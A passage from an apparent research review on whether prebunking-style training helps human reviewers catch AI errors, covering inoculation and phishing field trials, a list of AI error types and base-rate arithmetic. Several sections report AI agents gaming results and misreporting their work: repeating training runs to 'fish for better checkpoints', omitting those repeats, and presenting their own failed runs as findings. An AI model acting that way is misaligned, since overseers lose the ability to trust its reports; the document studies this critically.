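No participant in these experiments received more than one planned booster, so the best number is unknown. In a reply to a referee, published in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers wrote that the effects would very likely last for many months after more than five boosters. They based this on their model and on memory research suggesting that people forget more slowly after repeated practice. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

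The best spacing is unknown too. Maertens and colleagues planned all their boosters for about day 10, when they were also testing other groups, and never compared different days. An early booster might prevent some of the rapid loss in the first week. A later one might be more useful because people would have more to relearn and would be closer to when they need the training. In the first of the 2021 experiments, the gaps between follow-up tests grew from one week to four and then eight, but no other schedule was tested.

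There is more evidence about what a booster should contain. It should review the lesson, since the only booster that left it out had almost no effect. A new explanation may work better than showing the same material again, although this rests on the comparison of two videos. A short test also seems to help, at least when it comes right after the lesson. Nobody has compared a test with a memory video as boosters given several weeks after the lesson.

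Boosters may also be a better use of time than a longer first lesson. In one of the earlier video experiments, Maertens and colleagues found that the 30-second video could work as well as the longer version, and they suggest spending resources on boosters that strengthen memory instead. This makes sense for a video about one technique, but a course on several kinds of AI error would probably need a longer first session, because boosters can't refresh what people didn't learn properly the first time.

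The simplest booster for an employer to try would be a mixed test a few weeks after the course, of the same kind used to check whether the course still works. If the tests are repeated regularly, their results won't show how long the course's effect would have lasted without them, but an employer who plans to keep testing doesn't need to know that.

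## Does the training work outside the laboratory?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who agreed to take part in a study and finished the training before the test. Outside a study, people can skip a video or close a training page, and they may share a post they recognise as manipulative because they agree with it. Researchers who have tested such training in ordinary use have measured three outcomes: whether people can name a technique in a quiz, whether they judge content better, and whether they behave differently.

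Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on the others. A reviewer might know that AI systems invent references and still believe a fake one, or doubt it and approve the document anyway to meet a deadline.

In the laboratory, the size of the effect also depends on what people are asked. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of five 90-second videos on 5,416 Americans. Each video covered one technique, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. The videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by d = 0.28 to 0.68 when they judged whether a post used the technique, but by only 0.10 to 0.32 when they judged whether it was trustworthy and 0.10 to 0.22 when they rated their willingness to share it.

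### Naming a technique

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube in the United States. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them one headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from these viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisement.

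On average, viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely to name the technique correctly, a median of 18 hours after watching. The researchers measured the size of the gain with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of correct answers among viewers and non-viewers. The result was an h of 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. This is equivalent to a difference of 4.5 percentage points when about half of the answers are correct, and a smaller difference otherwise.

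The gain varied a lot between headlines. Viewers did no better than other users on a heart-warming story about an airline (h = 0.01). They did up to 10 points better on a claim that "we either need to improve our education system or deal with crime" (h = 0.21). Later descriptions of the study put the gain at 5% to 10%, but the upper end of that range applies only to this headline.

All six headlines used one of the two techniques, so the test could not detect false alarms. Viewers could also skip the advertisement, so the people who counted as trained had chosen to keep watching. The method is still cheap. At about 5 cents a view and an average gain of 4.5 percentage points, each additional person who can name the technique costs roughly $1.10.

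A larger campaign had a smaller effect. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google and Moonshot, a non-profit that works against online harms, showed prebunking videos to more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 1.53% in YouTube surveys during the campaign. Moonshot claims in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* to have helped over 1.5 million voters recognise manipulation techniques. An improvement of 1.53 percentage points among 120 million people would amount to about 1.8 million, so the claim may come from multiplying a very small average change by a very large audience.

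### The Instagram study

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a much larger gain from an even shorter video. The researchers showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, they asked in a poll whether a made-up headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the treated group, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

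This looks like the best evidence that the effect of a very short lesson can last, but one question with two answers is a poor test. Guessing would give 50%, so the control group did worse than chance. Something about the question must have drawn people to the wrong answer, perhaps the word "false" next to a headline that looked fake. The treated group did only about 10 points better than guessing. The poll also had no neutral headline, so it could not measure false alarms.

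The choice of participants is a bigger problem. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the control group. That is a reasonable substitute, because birth month should have little to do with the ability to spot manipulation. But they polled only the treated users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of the people it reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. People who watch half of an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than those who scroll past it.

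The response rates suggest that the groups did differ. About 0.85% of the treated group answered the poll, compared with 0.34% of the control group. The treated group was also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%). The researchers interpret the extra clicks as showing that the video led people to look for information. But the clicks could also mean that the treated group consisted of people who tend to interact with advertisements.

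Selection could explain the five-month result too. Capewell and colleagues found that a video's effect disappeared within 48 hours unless people took a test right after watching, so it would be surprising if a 19-second advertisement still had its full effect after five months. But a difference in the kinds of people in each group could easily last that long. The researchers who tested the advertisement think a lesson on a single technique may be easier to remember, but they acknowledge that more motivated users may have answered the follow-up poll. They also could not tell whether the same people answered both times, though they think it unlikely, so the follow-up can't show how much any one person remembered.

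A fairer comparison would have polled everyone who was due to see the advertisement, including those who scrolled past it. If the video improved scores by 21 points among the 12% who watched and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be about 2.6 points. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 5,000 answers per group, and the researchers had 403. Their choice is understandable, but it makes the 21-point gap an unreliable estimate of the video's effect.

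### Judging content

Biddlestone and colleagues also tested the European campaign's videos in controlled online experiments, about three months after the elections. They ran 13 surveys in 12 EU countries with 19,735 people aged 45 or over. Participants watched either highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi's career or a video on one of three techniques: scapegoating, discrediting opponents or taking information out of context.

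Everyone then saw a mix of manipulative and neutral posts on the same subjects. They rated how manipulative each post was and how willing they would be to share it, and chose the technique it used from a list that included "none of the above". The table shows the range of effect sizes (d) across the three 50-second videos for answers about posts related to the lesson.

| Outcome | Manipulative posts | Neutral posts |
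|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct technique, or "none of the above" | +0.21 to +0.36 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Rating the post as manipulative | +0.11 to +0.13 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Willingness to share the post | −0.04 to +0.07 | +0.08 to +0.15 |

Participants became slightly harsher on manipulative posts without becoming harsher on neutral ones, and the gap between the two ratings grew by d = 0.08 to 0.12. This is a small improvement in judgement, and these participants had to pay attention to the video to stay in the study. The 20-second versions had even less effect, and only the one on discrediting opponents had a detectable effect on this gap.

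Participants became better at naming techniques in manipulative posts but worse at recognising that neutral posts used none. Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement in "technique discernment" of 0.20 to 0.38 for the longer videos. They calculated this score by subtracting the percentage of correct answers for neutral posts from the percentage for manipulative posts. Someone who answered everything correctly would score 0 (100 − 100), while someone who found the technique in every post would score 100 (100 − 0). False alarms therefore raise the score, so it is better to look at the two kinds of post separately. For the 50-second videos, the gains on manipulative posts were larger than the losses on neutral ones. For the 20-second video on missing context, the gain and loss were nearly equal (+0.28 and −0.24).

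Oddly, people found more techniques in neutral posts but didn't rate those posts as more manipulative. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that participants may have applied their new labels too widely, or that unfamiliar wrong answers in the list confused them. They also warn that the answers about neutral posts were not very consistent, so some of the harm may be noise. If the list was the cause, a form that asks reviewers to pick a type of AI error could lead them to report errors that aren't there.

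The sharing results are also weaker than they first appear. Biddlestone and colleagues report that every video improved sharing decisions, but almost entirely because people became more willing to share neutral posts. The scapegoating video even made people slightly more willing to share manipulative posts.

### Changing what people share

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, measured what people actually posted and retweeted on Twitter, now X, rather than what they said they would share. They compiled a list of 967,640 accounts that followed users whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation. In two studies in 2021 and 2022, they aimed advertisements at users on this list. One group was meant to see a 30-second version of the emotional language video, and a control group a video about how children learn.

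The researchers expected the inoculated group to post and share less angry or fearful material and fewer links to unreliable news sites, but neither happened. In the 2021 study, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites. In the 2022 study, the few significant differences in emotional language were the opposite of what the researchers expected, probably by chance.

This is not good evidence that the video fails to change behaviour, because very few of the people in the study saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter targeted the advertisements at only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list and filled the remaining places with similar users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users saw a video. So at most 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen one, and the researchers did not know which ones.

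Suppose the video made its viewers share 20% fewer unreliable links, an impressive result. If 7.5% of the group had seen it, the group's total would fall by only 1.5%, and its rate would drop from about 0.470% to 0.463%. The two groups in the 2021 study already differed by more than half the size of that drop, in the wrong direction. Diluting an effect to 7.5% of its size means that a study needs about 178 times as many people to detect it (1 divided by 0.075 squared), so even hundreds of thousands of accounts may not be enough if the effect was small to begin with.

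Because the data were so noisy, the results also depended on which hours the researchers compared. Most of the emotions they measured differed significantly between the groups over the whole period, but almost none did in the hour before and after the campaign began. A different statistical method reversed the direction of some effects. Roozenbeek and colleagues warn that other field studies have chosen their time windows arbitrarily, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a short-lived success.

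They also invited users from the 2021 study to rate manipulative and neutral posts. With enough responses, this would have shown whether the video improved judgement even if it left sharing unchanged. They received only 68 valid responses and found no improvement, but with so few people they would probably have missed one.

The video might not have changed much even with better delivery. Few users share misinformation, and many of those who do are acting on political loyalty or habit, so a lesson on manipulation may not stop them. The video can only affect people who would otherwise share a misleading post by mistake and who see that post before they forget the lesson. Roozenbeek and colleagues suspect this group is very small.

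One study, by Lees and colleagues, found a longer-lasting effect. People who took a quiz on spotting internet trolls retweeted less for a week. But they retweeted less of everything, which may mean the quiz made them more cautious in general.

Unlike Twitter users, reviewers usually have no political reason to pass on a faulty summary, and accepting or rejecting work is their job. Better judgement should therefore change their behaviour more easily, provided they take the time to use it.

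### A workplace trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Spotting them is closer to a reviewer's situation, because employees have to notice an occasional bad message among many good ones. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California.

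Each month, the organisation sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the control group, or a training page if they were in one of four other groups. The training page was either static text or a set of interactive questions, and its advice was either general or specific to the email they had just fallen for. Like inoculation, the training warned people and explained examples of deception, but it was not inoculation because people received it only after making a mistake.

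Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjusting for differences between the emails. The improvement was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked in one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

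Errors in AI work may differ just as much in how easy they are to spot, so an employer who compares reviewers' results in January and June needs a control group that checks the same work.

The benefit was small partly because few employees took in the training. In a typical month, only about 10% of employees clicked and so had a chance to see a training page. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Volunteers in an earlier laboratory study had spent 15 minutes on their training.

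Requiring people to finish the training may not solve this. All employees also had to take an annual online security course that covered phishing at length. Those who had completed it recently were not significantly less likely to click than those who had completed it many months before. The course might have had a small lasting benefit, which this comparison would miss because every employee took it. But if its benefit had faded over time, the recently trained employees should have done better.

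Interactive training had a more hopeful result. Among employees shown the training, those who completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who did not. More careful employees may have been more likely to finish, which could explain the difference. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, completing the static page should also have been linked to lower odds of clicking, and it was not. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people completed the general interactive exercise only about half as often as the general static page, so finishing it may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

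The explanations in phishing training may also matter less than the reminder that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues cite a later trial by Lain and colleagues, in which employees who received training did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences for failing again. If the same is true of reviewing AI output, an employer could save time by sending regular reminders instead of running a course.

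The hospital trial counted clicks on fake emails, but not how often employees ignored or reported genuine ones, so the trained groups may just have become more reluctant to click on any link. A trial with reviewers should also count how often they flag correct work. It should include everyone assigned to the training, whether or not they finished it, because the employer will depend on all of them to check the work.

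## Do AI errors come in types that can be taught like manipulation techniques?

*Bad News* can cover its subject in six levels because manipulators reuse a small number of techniques. A similar course for reviewers would need a short list of AI failure types and something useful to teach about each one. Many manipulation techniques can be taught by a recognisable sign, such as emotional wording, but many AI errors have no such sign.

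### Seven types of error

The table is a working list with made-up examples. The agent in the last row is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.

| AI failure type | Example | Does the output show a sign? | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A legal memo cites a court case that does not exist | Rarely, because the format is usually right | Look up the reference |
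| Outdated fact | A tax guide gives last year's allowance as the current one | Only if it mentions a date | Compare it with a current official source |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | A user states the wrong filing deadline, and the answer plans around it | Only to someone who knows the deadline | Verify what the user assumed |
| Claim unsupported by the source | A summary says a drug worked, but the trial was inconclusive | No | Find the passage in the source |
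| Omitted condition | A lease summary says the tenant can leave at two months' notice, but not that this applies only after a year | No | Read the source for exceptions |
| Misread image | A report gives the wrong value for a bar in a chart | No, unless the chart is next to the text | Look at the image |
| Report of work not done | An agent says all its tests passed, but it never ran some of them | Rarely | Open the log or repeat the work |

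The evidence that these errors still occur ranges from benchmark scores to students' recollections. Misread images are the best measured. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

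In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models solved 65.6% of 2,876 visual questions. The researchers had kept only questions that people can answer, and they counted a question as solved if any of three tries was right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes another test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, with questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6%. The most common mistakes were missing a detail that decided the answer (21% of failures) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%).

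When AI models get a picture wrong, they usually misread something that is in it. In *StateSight* (2026), which used spatial puzzles, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving the image, and only a few answers contained invented visual facts. A reviewer who doesn't look at the picture has little reason to doubt a misreading.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students in autumn 2025 about AI errors they had met. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments on kinds of error concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other kind. But students remember striking cases, so their comments can't show how common the error is. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a much more favourable test, in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Even at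 that rate, about one in nine documents with 20 references would contain at least one invented reference, assuming each reference is independent of the others.

The survey also includes claims that the source does not support. One student asked for a summary of a scientific paper and received statistics and references that were not in it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates errors that contradict the material given to the model from errors that conflict with its training data or with reality. For example, an article might report that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, while the summary says the regulator rejected it. A reader can catch this error by checking the article, without knowing anything about vaccines. Sometimes, though, the source itself is wrong. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview used an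 April Fool's joke as its source in February 2025 when it told users about microscopic bees that power computers.

The best recent examples of omissions come from AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better technique for training AI. Although neither came close to a technique that human researchers had recently published, the models' write-ups implied success. Little in the write-ups was directly untrue, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

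Of these examples, the same experiment also comes closest to a report of work not done. When the agents failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In both cases the agents misdescribed work they had done, which is not quite the same as claiming a test that never ran, but the logs expose both kinds of error.

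Such problems may be common in AI-written research. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers found integrity defects in 114 and pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

Models give outdated facts because they learn from data collected up to a certain date. Owen and Bye's experiment depended on this limit. Fable 5 and Sol had not been trained on the published technique, while newer models trained on later data seem to have memorised it. If asked for the best available methods without internet access, the older models would have given an outdated answer that probably looked current.

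A model may also agree with a user's mistake. One student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey reported that when they gave a model a worked solution that was wrong, it solved the problem again their way instead of pointing out the error. Cossio lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" among the causes of hallucination. Neither source measures how often this happens in current models.

### How natural are these types?

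Other researchers divide up AI errors differently. Kelly and colleagues began with five broad categories, based on failures that people had shared on social media. When they sorted 500 trial questions, they found that these categories often mixed several skills, and they ended up with 23 narrower ones. Shoufan and Esmaeil used 42 labels for 152 comments. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the two most common mistakes together account for only 41% of failures. So AI errors don't seem to fall into six or seven natural types, and a course that covered every narrow category would be far too long to remember.

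The seven types also overlap. A model that misreads a chart may then write a sentence that the chart does not support, and an invented statistic in a summary could count as a fabrication or as an unsupported claim. This would be a serious problem for an engineer who wants to fix the cause, but it matters less to a reviewer, who only needs to know what to do and can find the chart error by looking at the chart, whichever type it is called.

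A course for reviewers could therefore group errors by the check that finds them. Reviewers have to open a source to find invented references, unsupported claims and omitted conditions, although they then have to do different things with it. The course would also spend little practice time on labels, which did not reliably help players reject misinformation in the feedback experiments with *Bad News*.

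### Errors without a persuader

Manipulation often leaves signs because it works through them. A post that spreads through fear has to contain something frightening, so readers can learn to look for frightening language. The writer can make the language subtler, but removing it altogether would stop the post from frightening people.

Shao argues that AI errors differ from manipulation because nobody needs to intend them. A language model generates text by predicting likely continuations, and the same process produces both true and false sentences. Remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume a human communicator with beliefs or motives. Shao also suggests that people may believe false AI output because it sounds fluent, coherent and authoritative, but presents this as speculation that needs testing. The conceptual essay gives reasons to doubt the analogy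 with manipulation but does not test whether training works.

The argument is strong for ordinary factual answers. A sign of error is useful only to the extent that it appears more often in faulty items than in sound ones, and a confident tone appears in both. Reviewers who learn to distrust that tone can become more suspicious of everything, but they can't use it to tell a real court case from an invented one.

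Some users think they can spot errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil collected 96 useful comments on how students detect them, and a little over half described a direct impression of the answer. Most often, students said that an answer was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Others distrusted answers that were too long, too detailed, too general or without sources.

This is weak evidence that errors are visible. Students can only describe errors they noticed, so the survey misses errors that read like correct work. An answer usually seems unexpected only to someone who already knows roughly what to expect, which many reviewers don't. Too much detail and too much generality are opposite signs, so a reviewer who treats both as warnings will doubt a lot of sound work.

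Agents' reports on their own work fit the analogy better. Transcripts from Owen and Bye's experiment show that both models recognised the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the write-ups resembled a human sales pitch. They barely acknowledged earlier work and described at length new mechanisms that did little.

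A reviewer could learn to notice that kind of overselling, much as an experienced scientist learns to distrust a paper that never mentions its competitors. But sound reports can also be enthusiastic, and the write-up of Sol's result omitted the decisive fact, the repeated runs. Training could prompt a reviewer to ask how many runs the agent made and which ones it reported, but the reviewer would still have to find the answer in the logs.

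### Learning when to check

If faulty and sound outputs look alike, a course has to teach reviewers to tell from the task when to check, rather than what errors look like. Reviewers would learn to search for any reference, compare any number taken from a chart with the chart itself, and find a current source for statements about things that change, such as prices, laws, office-holders and software versions. If the user's request contained an assumption, they would learn to verify it before reading the answer.

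These cues tell the reviewer which sources to open, but they do not show which outputs of a given kind are more likely to be wrong. They are still useful because a source gives the reviewer evidence that the output does not contain. In signal detection terms, discrimination improves because a fault that did not seem wrong before now seems clearly wrong, even though the reviewer is no better at reading AI text.

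Some errors take longer to check for than others. Searching for a court case may take a minute. Finding the passage behind a particular claim takes longer, but the reviewer can at least search for words from the claim. With an omitted condition there is nothing to search for, so the reviewer has to read the relevant part of the lease to discover that the two months' notice applies only after a year. Few employers could spare the time to do this for every output. They could reserve the slowest checks for work where an error would do the most harm, regardless of how convincing the output looks.

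Easier checks can mislead. Of the students' comments that mentioned verification, 30% described going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was. Repeating a question does catch some errors, because a second try may give a different answer. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and required consistent success across variants and repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models passed only 85.8% of the families, an average of about 19 failed families each.

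But a model can also repeat its mistake. One student complained that a model gave an incorrect answer and then "kept digging deeper". Another asked for sources and received fake ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also reports that when the models Epoch tested compared their own output with better human work, they preferred their own. A course should therefore explain that agreement between two answers from one model is much weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source.

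Even good checks miss the kind of error that only an expert would suspect. A person who does not know that a tax rule has an exception for small firms may read the cited page, find the general rule and approve the answer, because the exception is on a different page. Rules about when to check can make up for some missing subject knowledge, but not all of it.

### How long would a list stay useful?

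Models change faster than most training courses. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A lesson on spotting badly made basic charts would have lost much of its value for anyone using that model.

Models still fell short on harder tasks. In the October tests, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In the November tests, none of six models fully met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If an office switches from one to the other, its reviewers may face a different number and mix of errors, so a list of error types should name the system and the work it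 covers.

The faults that Hong describes in research tasks would also be hard to list. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In October, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph where an Epoch designer drew a clean one. A reviewer can't catch these faults by looking up facts, and has to know which finding matters to see that a report emphasises the wrong one.

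Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, makes the same point more generally in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick wrote that the remaining gaps were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's judgement, and Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models still fail some elementary questions. Both can be true if simple errors have become rare but haven't disappeared. In that case, a reviewer needs the old list for the occasional simple error and growing expertise for everything else.

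Building a list from a benchmark's error shares would also be a mistake, because those shares depend on how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues wrote their seed questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The questions also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. This is a sensible way to find embarrassing failures, but it leaves out most of what an office asks AI to do. The 73% share for visual perception therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the faults in ordinary AI work are misread images. If a course divided its time by these shares, reviewers who only see text would gain nothing from the three quarters spent on images.

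Some errors will probably remain however good the models get. Cossio sets out a mathematical argument that every language model must give wrong answers to some questions. Let h[i](s) be the answer that a model gives to question s after stage i of its training, and let f(s) be the correct answer. The model hallucinates, in this formal sense, if

for every stage i, there is a question s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

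The proof pairs each stage of training with a different question and defines the correct answer as something other than the model's answer at that stage. However long training continues, the model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

The proof defines the correct answers solely so that they differ from the model's, so it doesn't show that models must make mistakes about leases or tax allowances. It also doesn't show how often errors occur or what types they are. It gives an employer a reason in principle to keep checking AI output, but doesn't help them decide what to teach.

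The checks should stay useful longer than the list of error types. Comparing a summary with its source works equally well on a model that invents statistics and on a newer one that only leaves out an exception. An employer could record the faults that reviewers find, sorted by system and type of work, and use the record to revise the examples whenever the system changes. If reviewers already need a booster session every few weeks because they forget the course, that session could also replace outdated examples.

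### When most of the work is correct

Better models create another difficulty for reviewers, because as errors become rarer, a general increase in suspicion produces more false alarms for each additional error caught. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are faulty. The table applies the three reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates from the first section to this workload and to a test in which 500 of 1,000 items are faulty.

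| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 30) | Sound outputs flagged (of 970) | Share of flags that are right | Correct decisions at work | Correct decisions in a half-faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18 | 194 | 8% | 79.4% | 70% |
| More suspicious | 24 | 388 | 6% | 60.6% | 70% |
| Better judge | 24 | 194 | 11% | 80.0% | 80% |

The more suspicious reviewer catches six more faults than the untrained one and raises 194 more false alarms, or about 32 for each extra fault. If it takes ten minutes to investigate a flag, those false alarms take another 32 hours. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 32 times as bad as raising a false alarm. When one output in ten was faulty, it had to be only nine times as bad.

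This doesn't show up in a test where half the items are faulty. With 500 faulty and 500 sound items, the more suspicious reviewer catches 100 more faults but raises 100 more false alarms, so the total number of correct decisions stays the same. If the course designers care more about missed faults than false alarms, they may count the result as a success. At work, where sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 32 to 1, the same change in behaviour lowers the share of correct decisions from 79.4% to 60.6%.

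The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of reviewing. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 97% of the time, far more often than the better judge, but would let through all 30 faults. An employer who rewards reviewers for their share of correct decisions is therefore encouraging them to stop checking.

Visible signs are also less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a sign appears in 30% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Few of the surface cues that students mentioned are likely to be that good. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the sign would appear in 9 faulty outputs and 97 sound ones, so more than nine in ten outputs with the sign would be sound. Finding the sign is therefore a reason to open the source, but not grounds to reject the work.

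Reviewers probably behave differently when faults are rare, which the calculation so far doesn't take into account. In studies of visual search, including searches of simulated baggage scans, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more inclined to decide that nothing is there. Reviewing a document is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ, but a reviewer who has approved 60 sound summaries in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

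Suppose that rarity makes the untrained reviewer more reluctant to flag, by half a unit on the scale of c. Discrimination stays the same, but the hit rate falls from 60% to about 40% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 9%. The reviewer then catches 12 of the 30 faults and wrongly flags 87 sound outputs. A test taken on the day of the course, in which half the items were faulty, would have greatly overestimated how many faults this reviewer finds in an ordinary week. A little extra suspicion could then restore some of the lost hits, but it would also bring back false alarms.

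Reviewers also get little practice when faults are rare. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day needs ten working weeks to get through 1,000. If the 30 faults were spread evenly over seven types, this reviewer would meet each type about once every two and a half weeks, and would miss many of those examples without knowing it. Daily work alone is therefore unlikely to help reviewers retain what they learned in training.

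A realistic test is possible but slow, because at a fault rate of 3% it needs about 1,670 items to include 50 faulty ones. It would be more practical to slip a few outputs with known faults into reviewers' normal work over several months, as the hospital in the phishing trial did with simulated emails. Researchers could count false alarms on a sample of outputs that experts have confirmed are sound.

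## Does warning people about AI errors help them reject wrong answers?

Chatbot users often see a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". This is forewarning without any lesson on how AI systems go wrong. If such warnings worked, reviewers might not need a course. Inoculation theory gives little reason to expect that they do, and the video booster that only warned about manipulation added almost nothing. Experiments with AI warnings have had mixed results. In some, warned people rejected more wrong answers (hits) without rejecting more right ones (false alarms). In others, the warning had no effect.

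### Simulated diagnoses with a faulty AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe three experiments from the universities of La Rioja and Deusto in Spain. Participants played doctors and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. After some practice, they judged 60 images, each with a recommendation from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on all ten images with one particular 60/40 split of colours and right on the other 50. The researchers then switched off the AI and showed participants 25 more images.

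In the first experiment, 175 students worked with an AI. Before starting, some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment (198 people) and the third (243) tested a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased or give wrong recommendations. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

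The table shows how often people misclassified the images the AI got wrong and those with the opposite 60/40 split, which the AI got right. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where it was right | Errors on the first set of images once the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% | 19% |
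| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the risk of error made about half as many mistakes by following the AI as people who read nothing, and they did almost as well when the AI was right. This means the warning improved their judgement rather than just making them more suspicious.

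The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the difference while the AI was on shrank to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 16). The warning probably helps a little, but warned people in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors on these images as people who had no AI.

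Vicente and Matute draw two further conclusions that their data support only weakly. The first is that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. They reason that the warned group's error rate (15%) did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used the AI (6%), whereas the unwarned group's rate (24%) did. But an effect of the warning would show up as a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant. The second is that developers should state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group that read nothing, but it did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which they cite, also found no difference between the two wordings.

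Knowing how often an AI fails also seems different from catching its failures. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate afterwards (22%, against a true rate of 17%), yet they followed more wrong recommendations than any other group. Students who had read that the AI was 80% correct thought it had been wrong 35% of the time.

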